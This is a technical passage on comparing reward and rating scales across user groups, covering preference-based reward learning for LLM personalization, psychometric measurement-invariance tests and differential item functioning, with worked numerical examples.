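Some methods set the unit of reward by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* builds a user's reward from several components and makes their weights sum to one. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, do the same with the weights on a set of reward functions that all users share. This puts everyone on a common scale only if the same total weight means the same thing for everyone. Lee and colleagues mainly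 measure success by the share of held-out choices that the model predicts correctly. This can't be used to check that condition, because the share stays the same if one user's rewards all double or all rise by ten.

Even the order of the rewards can mislead. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choices alone can't separate what people value from what they notice or pick by habit. If people choose concise answers out of habit, their choices can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and still reverse the order those same people would reach by thinking it over.

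### What this means for per-group standardization

The best argument for standardizing is that, with comparison data alone, a group's mean reward is arbitrary, so removing it loses nothing. Leaving it in may do harm, since someone could mistake an arbitrary result of training for a gap in service. A team that has only such scores shouldn't report a mean of 0.3 for one group and 0.8 for another as a finding.

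But the argument supports subtracting the mean reward for each prompt, as ordinary GRPO does. The arbitrary constant depends on both the user and the prompt, so this subtraction removes it. P-GRPO instead subtracts a mean for the whole user group, which leaves differences between the prompts' constants in the advantages. These differences cancel in the expected update but add noise. Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in consistency, but also real differences in how much the answers matter to people.

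Reward levels can be compared across groups when zero has a fixed meaning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts human preferences with the automatic correctness checks available for mathematics and code. If such a check scores each answer 1 or 0, and 80% of A's answers pass but only 30% of B's do, we can't add 0.5 to each of B's rewards, because no answer can score 1.5. Levels are also comparable for accuracy, task completion and the right-or-wrong film predictions in P-GRPO's main test, so removing the group means from any of these rewards loses information.

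Ratings on a shared scale are an intermediate case. They indicate a level of reward because the ends of the scale are fixed, but two groups' levels are comparable only if both groups use the scale in the same way.

Choices can also show the level of reward if one option has the same value for everyone. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume such an "outside option" and set its utility, meaning its value to a person, to zero for every user. For an assistant, the outside option might be getting no answer. If B's members would rather have no answer than the one they got, that answer's utility is below zero for them, and adding a constant that raised it above zero would contradict their choice. The assumption is strong, because someone with no other source of advice loses more by going without an answer than someone with a doctor in the family.

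### How Variational Preference Learning rescaled rewards

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with VPL, the method they present in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. VPL adapts its reward model to each user from a few of that user's choices, and the resulting rewards had vastly different scales for different users. This made it hard to train one policy for all users and to find the situations in which they disagreed.

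Their solution replaces an answer's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other answers in the data. Suppose a user's fitted rewards for three answers are 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the second with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.88, so its new reward is 0.81. The other two get 0.50 and 0.19.

The new rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but they still can't be compared across users. The two probabilities in any pair of answers sum to one, so if the program compares every answer with every other, each user's average is 0.5 however good or bad the answers are. Differences in consistency between users also remain. For a user with the same preferences and half the noise, the three rewards would be 0.93, 0.50 and 0.07.

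Poddar and colleagues compared four versions in a simulated maze, where an agent had to reach the goal that a particular user preferred:

- Using preference probabilities gave the highest success rate.
- Leaving the rewards unscaled did worse.
- Dividing all rewards by the largest reward for any user also did worse in the maze, though it did about as well as probabilities in a second task, where a robot arm moved objects on a table.
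- Dividing each user's rewards by that user's mean was "catastrophic", which the researchers attribute to highly biased estimates.

Dividing by the mean may have failed because the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1, so dividing by it leaves them unchanged. Subtracting 2 from each gives 0, −1 and −2, which predict the same choices. But their mean is −1, so dividing by it gives 0, 1 and 2, which reverses the order. Per-group standardization can't reverse the order, because a standard deviation is never negative. Poddar and colleagues didn't test per-group standardization, so their result isn't evidence against it. They also compared the schemes only in simulated control tasks, not in training a language model to write answers.

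### Averaging over users who disagree

Later work asks how well comparisons can serve a mixed population. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the same consistency parameter β applies to all users. If each user makes one choice, then even with unlimited users every method has a distortion of at least

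(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

in some population. With β = 5, users pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, yet the bound is still 2.53. In the worst case, then, the best method delivers about 39% of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head choices, reaches this bound. Standard RLHF has a higher worst case.

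Asking each user many questions would recover their utilities only up to an added constant, and distortion depends on that constant. If everyone values two answers at 0.2 and 0.1, serving the worse one gives a distortion of 2. If they value them at 0.9 and 0.8, their choices look the same, but the distortion is 1.125.

Aouad and colleagues show that a standard fit can also rank options in the wrong order. In one version of their example, 70% of users value an answer at 1 and the rest value it at −10, with the outside option at zero. The average is −2.3, so the population would be better off without the answer. But about 51% of choices favour it, because the majority pick it 73% of the time and the others can only refuse it, however strongly they dislike it. The fitted reward is therefore positive. More generally, they prove that for normally distributed data, the standard fit gives the least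 weight to the users who choose most decisively.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, uses only which option most people choose. It recovers the correct order if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with personas modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would still fail in the example above, where most choices favour the harmful answer and the utilities aren't symmetric. A small user group with a strong need can break that symmetry.

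Rules that protect the worst-off depend even more on levels. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a family of rules that runs from averaging everyone's reward to counting only the lowest. Suppose A gives two answers rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, and B gives them 0.3 and 0.5. Both averaging and counting only the lowest reward favour the second answer. Now add 1 to both of B's rewards, a change that can't be detected from B's comparisons between answers. Averaging still favours the second answer, but the lowest reward is now 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so counting only the lowest favours the first.

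### Measuring the shortfall from a group's own best

Regret is the difference between the best reward a group could have had and the reward it got. Comparing regret across groups doesn't require a common zero, because a constant added to both rewards cancels. For example, if B's best possible reward is 0.60 and its regret is 0.30, adding 10 to all of B's rewards leaves its regret at 0.30. The comparison does require a common unit, since doubling B's rewards doubles its regret.

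Kim and colleagues use this property to improve language model training. They score each step of a model's reasoning by how far it falls short of the best policy from the same point. Rewards that lead to the same best policy can differ by a term that depends only on the context, and this term cancels in their measure of regret. The method doesn't supply a common unit of reward for two groups of users.

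Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, apply the idea of a group's own best to user groups, but as a ratio between what each group gets and what it would get from the best fixed mix of answers for that group. Their algorithm, GLHF, needs one choice from each user and the user's group memberships, which may overlap. It achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, and does better for groups whose members largely agree.

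To test it, the researchers took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one choice per person for training, and measured welfare with held-out ratings. Averaged over repeated runs, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF, which learns one mix for everybody. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12. NLHF raised welfare for the population as a whole but lowered it for several subgroups. The experiment shows that group labels can help a method that learns only from choices, though the researchers needed ratings to measure the benefit.

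Neither regret nor distortion shows when even a group's best option is poor. If a group dislikes all four coffees equally, its distortion is 1 and its regret is zero. Both measures also depend on the available options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. A group with no regret today could have high regret once a better model comes out, even though the group's answers haven't changed.

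The choice of benchmark also matters. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025), a study of how planners should assign policies to different people, measures each subgroup's regret, which is its shortfall from its own best outcome, and discusses planners who dislike unequal regret. It warns that a benchmark for a broader group can show zero regret and no inequality even when the policy badly hurts one subgroup.

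### The older dispute about comparing people

Economists argued about the same problem long before reward models existed. Sceptics, of whom Lionel Robbins was the best known, accept that a person's choices reveal what that person prefers, but deny that any observation can establish that one person gains more than another. They hold that such a claim rests on a value judgement. Yet in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997), Robbins described the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender".

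One response is to rescale everyone's utilities by a common rule. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a LessWrong forum post, describes several such rules. Range normalization sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so a mild wish for bullet points counts as much as the need for a correct drug dose. Variance normalization gives everyone's utilities the same spread across the options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this method most plausibly gives everyone an equal say.

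Per-group standardization applies variance normalization to groups of users. Giving groups equal say is a reasonable way to decide how much influence each should have, but it doesn't measure how well off anyone is. The result also depends on which options are included. B's five rewards have a standard deviation of 0.20, so the answer at 0.40 has a standardized reward of 0.5. Without the lowest and highest answers, the standard deviation is 0.08 and the same answer gets 1.2. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a related post, notes that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person dictate the outcome has this kind of dependence and can be manipulated by lying.

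A sceptic can still accept a comparison of pass rates, because it concerns what the answers achieved and makes no claim about anyone's satisfaction.

### What each type of reward identifies

For every type of reward, a team should save the raw score, the prompt, the user group and the scorer's version before any rescaling. The version matters because retraining a reward model can shift all its scores by an arbitrary amount. The last column lists what else to save.

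| Type of reward | What it identifies | What else to log |
|---|---|---|
| A user's choices between two answers | That user's preferences among answers to one prompt, relative to the user's consistency; no level | User, both answers, order shown |
| Score from a reward model trained on choices | Predicted differences between answers to one prompt; no comparable level across prompts or groups | Training data, any centering inside the model |
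| Choices against a fixed outside option | Whether an answer is better or worse than that option; a common level if the option is worth the same to everyone | Exact wording of the option |
| Rating on a shared scale | A level, comparable if both groups use the scale alike | User, wording and language of the scale |
| Pass or fail, accuracy, task completion | A success rate, comparable if the tasks and checks are equivalent | Task, difficulty, reason for failure |
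| Regret | Shortfall from the group's best available answer; no common zero needed, but a common unit | All candidate answers and their scores |
| Standardized reward | Order and relative spacing within one user group | Mean and standard deviation used, and when the program computed them |

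## Testing whether ratings mean the same thing in both groups

Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and questionnaires, have a standard procedure that partly checks whether two groups use a rating scale in the same way. It requires several questions about the same experience, so a team can use it on a satisfaction survey but not on a single star rating.

### The factor model

Suppose a company asks members of A and B to score four statements about its assistant from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The statements are that the assistant understood them, gave correct answers, gave useful answers, and was respectful.

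In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith gave the usual definition of measurement invariance, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is a person's answers, ξ is the experience behind them, g is the person's group, and F is the probability distribution of the answers. The equation holds when people with the same experience have the same chance of giving each answer, regardless of their group.

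Nobody can observe ξ directly, so analysts test the equation with a factor model, which explains the answers to several questions by one underlying quantity:

x = τ + λξ + ε

A person's answer to a question is x = τ + λξ + ε, where ξ is the person's experience. The intercept τ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and the loading λ is how much the expected answer rises when ξ rises by one. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer to that question, such as a slip or a misreading. Experience has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A.

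In the invented numbers below, B's average experience is −1, or one standard deviation worse than A's. If each of the four questions had the same intercept and loading in both groups, B's mean on each would be the intercept minus the loading.

| Question | Intercept and mean in A | Loading | B's mean if the question works alike | B's actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood me | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
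| Correct | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Useful | 3.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Respectful | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

A single rating gives only one mean and one variance per group, too little to estimate an intercept, a loading and an error variance. Three questions are enough to estimate the model. With a fourth, the analyst can check whether one underlying experience explains the answers.

### Four levels of invariance

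The analyst fits the factor model to both groups at once and then requires more and more of its numbers to be equal.

Configural invariance requires only that the same questions depend on the same underlying experience in both groups. The intercepts, loadings and errors may all differ. The survey would fail if A's members answered all four questions from one overall impression while B's members had separate impressions of the assistant's competence and manners. A single satisfaction score would then not describe B's members. If the survey passes, the company can speak of overall satisfaction in both groups, but it can't yet compare any numbers between them.

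Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be equal. Suppose B's members mostly ask for stories, so whether an answer is "correct" has little to do with how satisfied they are. The loading of the question about correctness might be 0.6 in A and 0.1 in B, and the survey would fail this test. If the loadings are equal, researchers can compare relationships such as regression coefficients, according to *Measurement Invariance* (Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues, 2020). For example, the company could compare how much a ten-second wait lowers satisfaction in A and in B, as long as waiting affects the answers only through satisfaction. It still couldn't compare average satisfaction, because B's intercepts might be lower.

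Scalar invariance also requires the intercepts to be equal. Any difference between the groups' average answers must then come from experience, so the gap on each question has to be proportional to its loading. In the table, the gaps on the first three questions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, which match the loadings. The gap on "respectful" is 1.0 instead of 0.4, so the survey fails the test for scalar invariance.

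The translators may have chosen a word closer to "deferential", which B's members are slower to agree with. Or the assistant might use an informal word for "you" that B's members find rude. In that case the failure comes from a real flaw in the service that the other three questions don't detect.

Meitinger and colleagues call scalar invariance a precondition for comparing group means, and note that international surveys rarely achieve it. If the company added up the four answers, it would find a gap of 3.2 points, compared with 2.6 if "respectful" worked the same way in both groups. Even if the ratings passed a test of scalar invariance, one group might still be marking harshly in a way that lowers every answer in proportion to its loading, because a worse experience would produce the same pattern.

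Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. The survey would fail this requirement if B's members answered more haphazardly, perhaps because they filled it in on small phone screens. Haphazard answers mostly average out in a group mean, but they matter for individuals. Suppose the company contacts every user whose four answers total less than 12, and one user from each group has an experience that would give an expected total of 16. If the error in the total has a standard deviation of 1.3 in A and 2.6 in B, the company has about a 0.1% chance of contacting the user from A and a 6% chance of contacting the user from B. Meredith concluded for this kind of reason that comparing individuals requires strict invariance.

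Even strict invariance isn't enough for some comparisons of individuals, as Sočan (2026) shows in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*. Sočan starts from the total instead of the experience, and asks whether two people with the same total have the same expected experience. Part of any unusually high or low total is error, so the best estimate of a person's experience lies somewhere between what the total suggests and the average of that person's group. If the groups have different averages, the estimates differ too. When the totals are equally reliable in both groups, the difference is

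κ(1 − ω)

where κ is B's average experience, with A's set to zero, and ω is the share of the variance in totals that comes from experience. With the loadings in the table and an error standard deviation of 1.3 in both groups, ω is 0.8. A member of B then has an expected experience 0.2 standard deviations worse than a member of A with the same total. A company that has established invariance can compare A with B, but it should be wary of ranking individual users from both groups on one list.

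### Cut-offs for a loss of fit

Each added requirement usually makes the model fit the data a little worse, so the analyst needs a rule for how much worse is too much. The traditional rule is a chi-square test of whether chance could explain the loss of fit. With a large sample, this test rejects requirements over differences too small to matter, so most analysts look at changes in fit indices instead.

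The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model fits than a model in which the questions are unrelated, and a perfect fit scores 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the number of restrictions in the model. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the average gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. RMSEA and SRMR are both 0 for a perfect fit.

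The usual cut-offs come from a simulation study, *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007). Chen's rule is to reject invariance when CFI falls by the amount shown and at least one of the other two indices also reaches its cut-off.

| Change in fit | When making loadings equal | When making intercepts or error variances equal |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in CFI | 0.010 | 0.010 |
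| Rise in RMSEA | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rise in SRMR | 0.030 | 0.010 |

Other simulations support a much stricter limit. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008) generated data that violated invariance and found that a cut-off of 0.002 for the drop in CFI performed well. A drop of 0.005 would exceed that cut-off, although it would pass by Chen's standard.

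Chen also found that when the faulty questions all err in the same direction, a larger share of them doesn't always produce a larger change in fit, probably because the model can fit a shift shared by most questions as a difference in experience. If translators made three of the four statements harder to agree with, the fourth might look like the faulty one.

The changes in fit are also smaller when the groups have unequal sizes. This is a serious problem for comparing a majority with a minority, because most of the data come from the majority, and a model that fits the majority well can score well overall. An analyst can repeat the test on equal-sized random samples from both groups, though this loses some precision.

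### Partial invariance

When only one or two questions fail, analysts often accept partial invariance. They give each group its own intercept or loading on those questions and use the rest to compare the groups. In the example, the company would give "respectful" an intercept of 4.4 in A and 3.8 in B. For each of the other three questions, the gap divided by the loading is 1, so B's average experience is estimated at −1.

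The same answers also fit a very different conclusion. Suppose "respectful" is the only question that means the same thing in both groups. Dividing its gap of 1.0 by its loading of 0.4 gives B an average experience of −2.5. The other three questions would then have higher intercepts in B than in A, by 1.2, 0.9 and 1.2 points, as if B's members judged competence generously. Both explanations reproduce all eight means exactly.

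Analysts normally choose the first version because it assumes one faulty question instead of three. That is sensible if faults are rare and unrelated, but analysts can't confirm this from the data. If the assistant really is rude to B's members, the adjustment also removes a legitimate complaint from the estimated gap in experience. Once "respectful" has a separate intercept in each group, the groups' averages on that question no longer affect the estimate.

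*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) describes a related method called alignment, which tolerates small differences in many questions. It searches for the solution with the most nearly equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Its developers, Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén, first suggested that comparisons would usually be valid if up to 20% of the loadings and intercepts differed between groups, and later accepted higher percentages. Like partial invariance, alignment works best when most questions are sound.

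### Why the test needs raw scores

Per-group standardization makes the scalar test meaningless. The test works by asking whether one value of κ, B's average experience, can explain the group's means on all the questions. With raw scores, two of the equations are

- Understood me: 3.2 = 4.0 + 0.8κ, so κ = −1
- Respectful: 3.4 = 4.4 + 0.4κ, so κ = −2.5

These values conflict, which is how the analyst learns that something is wrong.

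Now suppose the company standardizes every question within each group before the analysis. All four means become zero in A and zero in B. The intercepts are then zero, and the loadings of the two questions become 0.8 and 0.5:

- Understood me: 0 = 0 + 0.8κ, so κ = 0
- Respectful: 0 = 0 + 0.5κ, so κ = 0

The equations agree perfectly whatever B's raw means were, so the scalar test can't fail and the estimated difference in experience is always zero. CFI and RMSEA may improve slightly at this step, because the model gains restrictions without fitting any worse. An analyst who didn't know about the standardization could report that the survey works the same way in both groups and that both are equally satisfied.

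Standardization also distorts the metric test. Suppose "understood me" has a raw loading of 0.8 in both groups, but an error variance of 0.36 in A and 0.80 in B. If experience has a standard deviation of 1 in both, the answers have a standard deviation of 1.0 in A and 1.2 in B. Dividing each group's answers by their standard deviation gives loadings of 0.80 and 0.67. A difference in noise then looks like a difference in what the question measures.

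Standardizing over both groups together does no harm, because it applies the same mean and standard deviation to everyone.

### A survey of Asian and white patients

Health researchers have used these tests on the same kind of question the company faces. Asian Americans tend to report worse experiences of medical care than white Americans, and researchers wanted to know whether they receive worse care or rate similar care lower. *Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS®) survey of experiences* (Ahmedov, Pourat and colleagues, 2021) compared roughly 5,100 Asian patients with roughly 215,000 non-Hispanic white patients across the United States.

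Of the survey's 15 questions, eight were about the doctor's communication and overall rating, five were about access to care, such as how quickly patients got appointments, and two were about the courtesy and helpfulness of office staff. The researchers fitted a model with one underlying experience for each area. They used a method designed for answers in ordered categories, which replaces each intercept with several thresholds between answers. With this method, the chi-square statistic fell when they made the loadings equal, although a more restricted model should fit no better. Because these statistics aren't directly comparable between models, they repeated the analysis with two other methods, including maximum likelihood, which treated the answers as continuous.

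| Model | CFI, categories | RMSEA, categories | CFI, maximum likelihood | RMSEA, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.993 | 0.031 | 0.950 | 0.056 |
| Metric | 0.994 | 0.027 | 0.950 | 0.054 |
| Scalar | 0.994 | 0.025 | 0.949 | 0.053 |
| Scalar, with the same average and spread of experience in both groups | 0.995 | 0.024 | 0.948 | 0.053 |

The survey easily meets Chen's cut-offs for CFI and RMSEA. Ahmedov and colleagues concluded that the differences in scores probably reflected differences in care. After they adjusted for age, gender, education and self-rated health, Asian patients averaged 72.10 out of 100 for access, compared with 79.10 for white patients. For office staff, the averages were 92.74 and 94.85. Asian patients also rated their doctors lower and were less likely to recommend them, but the groups didn't differ significantly on communication.

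The last row of the table weakens the statistical part of this argument. The model in that row assumes that both groups had the same average experience and that the questions work identically in both, so it predicts equal averages on every question. The unadjusted averages for access were 68.76 and 79.89, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation, yet the model fits almost as well as the ordinary scalar model by maximum likelihood and slightly better by the other method. The fit indices therefore barely reflected the difference that the researchers went on to report, and they could have missed a shift in the intercepts of similar size. A likely reason is that Asian patients made up only about 2.3% of the two groups combined.

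The chi-square statistic was more sensitive. Estimated by maximum likelihood, it rose by 499 when the researchers made the intercepts equal, far more than chance would explain. Exact scalar invariance therefore doesn't hold, though in a sample this large the violation may be trivial. The statistic then rose from 61,858 to 63,751 when the researchers also made the average and spread of experience equal.

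The pattern of scores gives some separate support for a real difference. If Asian patients generally rated more harshly, they should have given clearly lower scores for communication too. However, the access questions had answers from "never" to "always", while the communication questions mostly had answers from "no" to "yes, definitely". Patients who avoid the word "always" would therefore lose points mainly on access. Avoiding "always" can't explain the small gap in office staff scores, because those questions used the same answers as the communication questions. Ahmedov and colleagues also lacked information on English proficiency, time in the United States and national origin, any of which could affect both the care patients receive and how they read the questions.

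### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

Many methodologists treat measurement invariance as a requirement for comparing groups. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues say in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that group comparisons are meaningful and unbiased only if the scale is invariant, and Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparison. Few international surveys reach scalar invariance, so applying this requirement strictly would rule out most comparisons of countries.

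Christian Welzel and colleagues challenged the rule in *Non-invariance* and elaborated on their argument in *Against the mainstream*, a reply to their critics. They argue that a scale with fixed ends can produce non-invariance by arithmetic alone when groups have very different means. Suppose nearly all of A's members gave the assistant 5 out of 5 for usefulness. Their answers could hardly vary with their experience, so the loading for A would be close to zero. B's members, with an average of 3, could vary in both directions. The survey would fail the metric test because A was served so much better than B. If the company then refused to compare the groups, it would discard its data in the cases where the service gap was largest.

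Welzel and colleagues also question whether a factor model suits such scores. The model treats the answers as symptoms of one underlying experience, so the answers should be correlated. But some scores are just totals. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, where a survey can add up beer and wine whether or not people who drink more of one also drink more of the other. Correctness and respect may be like beer and wine here, since an assistant can be polite and wrong. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical support for treating their own scale as a total, and don't discuss how this makes a scale harder to validate. The reply applies to the company too. If it treats its survey score as a total, the answers no longer need to be correlated, but B's members might still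 understand "respectful" differently.

Other critics object mainly to making the test a requirement for comparing groups. Bratt quotes Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke, who argued in 2023 that invariance tests shouldn't replace the harder, non-statistical work of showing that questions are equivalent. David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner wrote in 2024 that the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate was unhelpful. They worried that it would disadvantage researchers who collect data in several countries relative to those who stay on their home campus. A company could have a similar perverse incentive to survey only the majority if including a minority drew objections.

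*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) traces the strict standards to tests for selecting individuals, such as intelligence tests, where fairness requires removing irrelevant cultural influences. It argues that researchers comparing societies often want to measure cultural differences. Its main example is an eight-question scale of how fair people consider their society, given in 30 countries. The scale failed the invariance tests, but countries' average scores correlated at 0.60 with indicators of good government. Adjusting the scores by alignment reduced the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened the correlation with two of the three outside measures.

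Defenders of invariance testing doubt that such correlations can replace it. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, the reply by Fischer, Karl and colleagues, makes this objection. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a direct response to the 2025 article, examined the problem using simulated data similar to that of the 30 countries. Shifts in how people answered could weaken the correlations with outside measures, for example when the shifts ran opposite to the real differences. Shifts in the same direction as the real differences could inflate the correlations. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the scores are free of bias.

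The case for relying on correlations with outside measures is weaker still for two user groups. A correlation across 30 countries can be high even if some countries fall far from the overall pattern. In the fairness study, India scored high despite low scores for governance and social mobility. With only A and B, a correlation can't be tested, because a straight line fits any two points. The argument about culture also applies less well here. Someone studying culture may want the scores to include cultural habits in how people respond, but a company that wants to know whether B gets worse answers needs to separate those habits from service quality.

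Bratt offers evidence that the choice of method sometimes matters little. He compared simple national averages with factor scores that allowed for non-invariance, using answers about trust from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. The two were practically indistinguishable, although the simple averages could give confidence intervals that were too narrow. This is reassuring about small faults in single questions, but it is weaker evidence about a general habit of answering harshly or generously. Both methods use the same answers, so a habit that affects every question would distort both. Bratt also stresses that passing an invariance test doesn't guarantee that the measures are equivalent.

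For the four-question survey, a strict defender of the test would have the company withhold the comparison or adjust for "respectful" first. A critic would let it report the raw gap of 3.2 points and look for other evidence. A failed test is a poor reason to ignore a possible service gap, especially when the gap may have caused the failure. But the raw total is hard to interpret until the problem with "respectful" is explained. The company can report the gap on each question, along with the estimate of B's experience with and without the adjustment.

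Some researchers now mainly want to find out what causes non-invariance. The usual test doesn't identify the cause, so Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024) provide a way to reason about possible causes in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* recommends drawing the suspected causes in a diagram and including them in the statistical model. Meitinger and colleagues point to studies that combine the statistical test with qualitative methods, such as interviews. The company could ask some of B's members what they had in mind when they scored the assistant on respect. The translation needs repair if they describe a word in the questionnaire that sets a high standard, and the assistant needs repair if they say it addressed them too familiarly.

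## Finding single questions that work differently between groups

Analysts use the invariance tests described so far to assess a survey's questions together. They can also check each question separately to see whether members of A and B with the same overall experience answer it differently. Psychometricians call such a difference differential item functioning (DIF), and they call a real difference in the groups' underlying experience *impact*.

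Suppose a company asks users in groups A and B whether the assistant understood their question. In both groups, 80% of people with a good overall experience say yes, compared with 40% of those with a poor one. If three quarters of A's members have a good experience but only a quarter of B's do, 70% of A and 50% of B will say yes. The whole 20-point gap is impact, because people with the same experience are equally likely to say yes in either group. Wallin and Huang (2026) stress in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, that a gap in raw answers is no evidence of DIF and that equal raw answers don't rule it out.

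### Matching users with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the best-known method in 1959, for studies of disease. The analyst sorts users into strata by their answers to the other questions, which stand in for their overall experience, and compares groups A and B within each stratum. Suppose the company has two strata, each with 100 users from each group.

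| Answers to the other questions | A, yes | A, no | B, yes | B, no | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative (low stratum) | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 2.00 |
| Mostly positive (high stratum) | 80 | 20 | 67 | 33 | 1.97 |

In the low stratum, the odds of a yes are 40 to 60 in A and 25 to 75 in B, so A's odds are twice B's. The high stratum gives almost the same ratio. The procedure combines the strata into one common odds ratio, α. With N as the number of users in a stratum,

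α = Σ(A yes × B no / N) / Σ(A no × B yes / N) = (15 + 13.2) / (7.5 + 6.7) = 1.99

Matching is essential here because raw answers can hide the difference. If five sixths of B's members were in the high stratum, 60% of B would say yes, the same as A's overall rate. B's members would still be less likely to say yes than members of A who answered the other questions similarly.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organization, converts α to a scale called delta by taking its natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. Here delta is −1.6, and the minus sign means that B's members find it harder to say yes. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, explains how ETS sorts questions by the size of delta:

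- Category A: delta is below 1 in size or not significantly different from zero.
- Category B: everything between A and C.
- Category C: delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.

A delta of −1.6 is large enough for category C. But with only 400 users, its standard error is about 0.53, so the delta is significantly different from zero but its absolute value is not significantly greater than 1. The question therefore belongs in category B for now. With slightly more than twice as many users and the same percentages, it would move to C.

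An analysis of many survey questions can also flag some by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report by the testing organization ACT, warns that when an analysis flags only about 5% of questions, a large share of the flags may be false alarms. Raising the threshold for flagging removes some of them but also misses more real DIF.

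For questions with a rating scale, analysts can compare average scores within strata instead of odds. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) divides the matched difference in average score by the standard deviation of the scores, and classifies a significant result as intermediate from 0.17 and large from 0.25. It also uses ten strata. With only two, B's members in the low stratum may have had worse experiences than A's members in the same stratum, and the analysis would then count some impact as DIF.

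Even exact matching on scores leaves a little of this problem. Sočan's result about equal totals implies that if B's experience is worse on average, a member of B probably had a slightly worse experience than a member of A with the same score. A sound question can then show a small gap between the groups. The error shrinks as the matching score becomes more reliable, which usually takes more questions.

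### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Logistic regression does the same job with a formula for the log-odds of a yes:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G)

S is the score on the other questions, and G is 0 for members of A and 1 for members of B. The analyst starts with the first two terms, then adds b₂G and finally b₃(S × G), checking after each addition whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain.

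If adding b₂ improves the fit and adding b₃ doesn't, the question has uniform DIF, which means the gap in log-odds is the same at every level of the score. In the example, S is 0 for the low stratum and 1 for the high one. Adding b₂ improves the fit by 9.5 on the chi-square scale, where 3.8 is significant at the 5% level, and adding b₃ improves it by only 0.001. The estimate of b₂ is −0.69, so B's odds are half of A's.

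If b₃ matters, the DIF is non-uniform, which means the gap between the groups depends on the score. Suppose 50 of B's 100 members in the low stratum and 60 of its 100 members in the high stratum say yes. B is now 10 points ahead of A in the low stratum and 20 points behind in the high one. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure averages these opposite gaps into an odds ratio of 1.24 and a delta of −0.5, which puts the question in ETS's category A, for little or no difference. Logistic regression detects the non-uniform DIF, because adding b₃ improves the fit by 10.6. In B, feeling understood is less closely related to the rest of the experience.

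The regression can also include several characteristics at once. Wallin and Huang describe a question that shows little DIF by gender or by language background but works differently for multilingual girls. Tree-based methods search the recorded characteristics for such combinations. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts these methods to find people for whom a machine learning model's predictions are biased or erratic.

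### Choosing the questions to match on

All of this assumes that the other questions, which psychometricians call anchors, work the same way in both groups. If some anchors also have DIF, the analyst matches the wrong people.

In Wallin and Huang's five-question example, members of A and B with the same level of experience have the same log-odds of answering yes to the first three questions, but B's log-odds are 0.6 higher on the fourth and 0.8 higher on the fifth. If the analyst tests each question against the other four, its apparent DIF is roughly its own shift in log-odds minus the average shift of the others.

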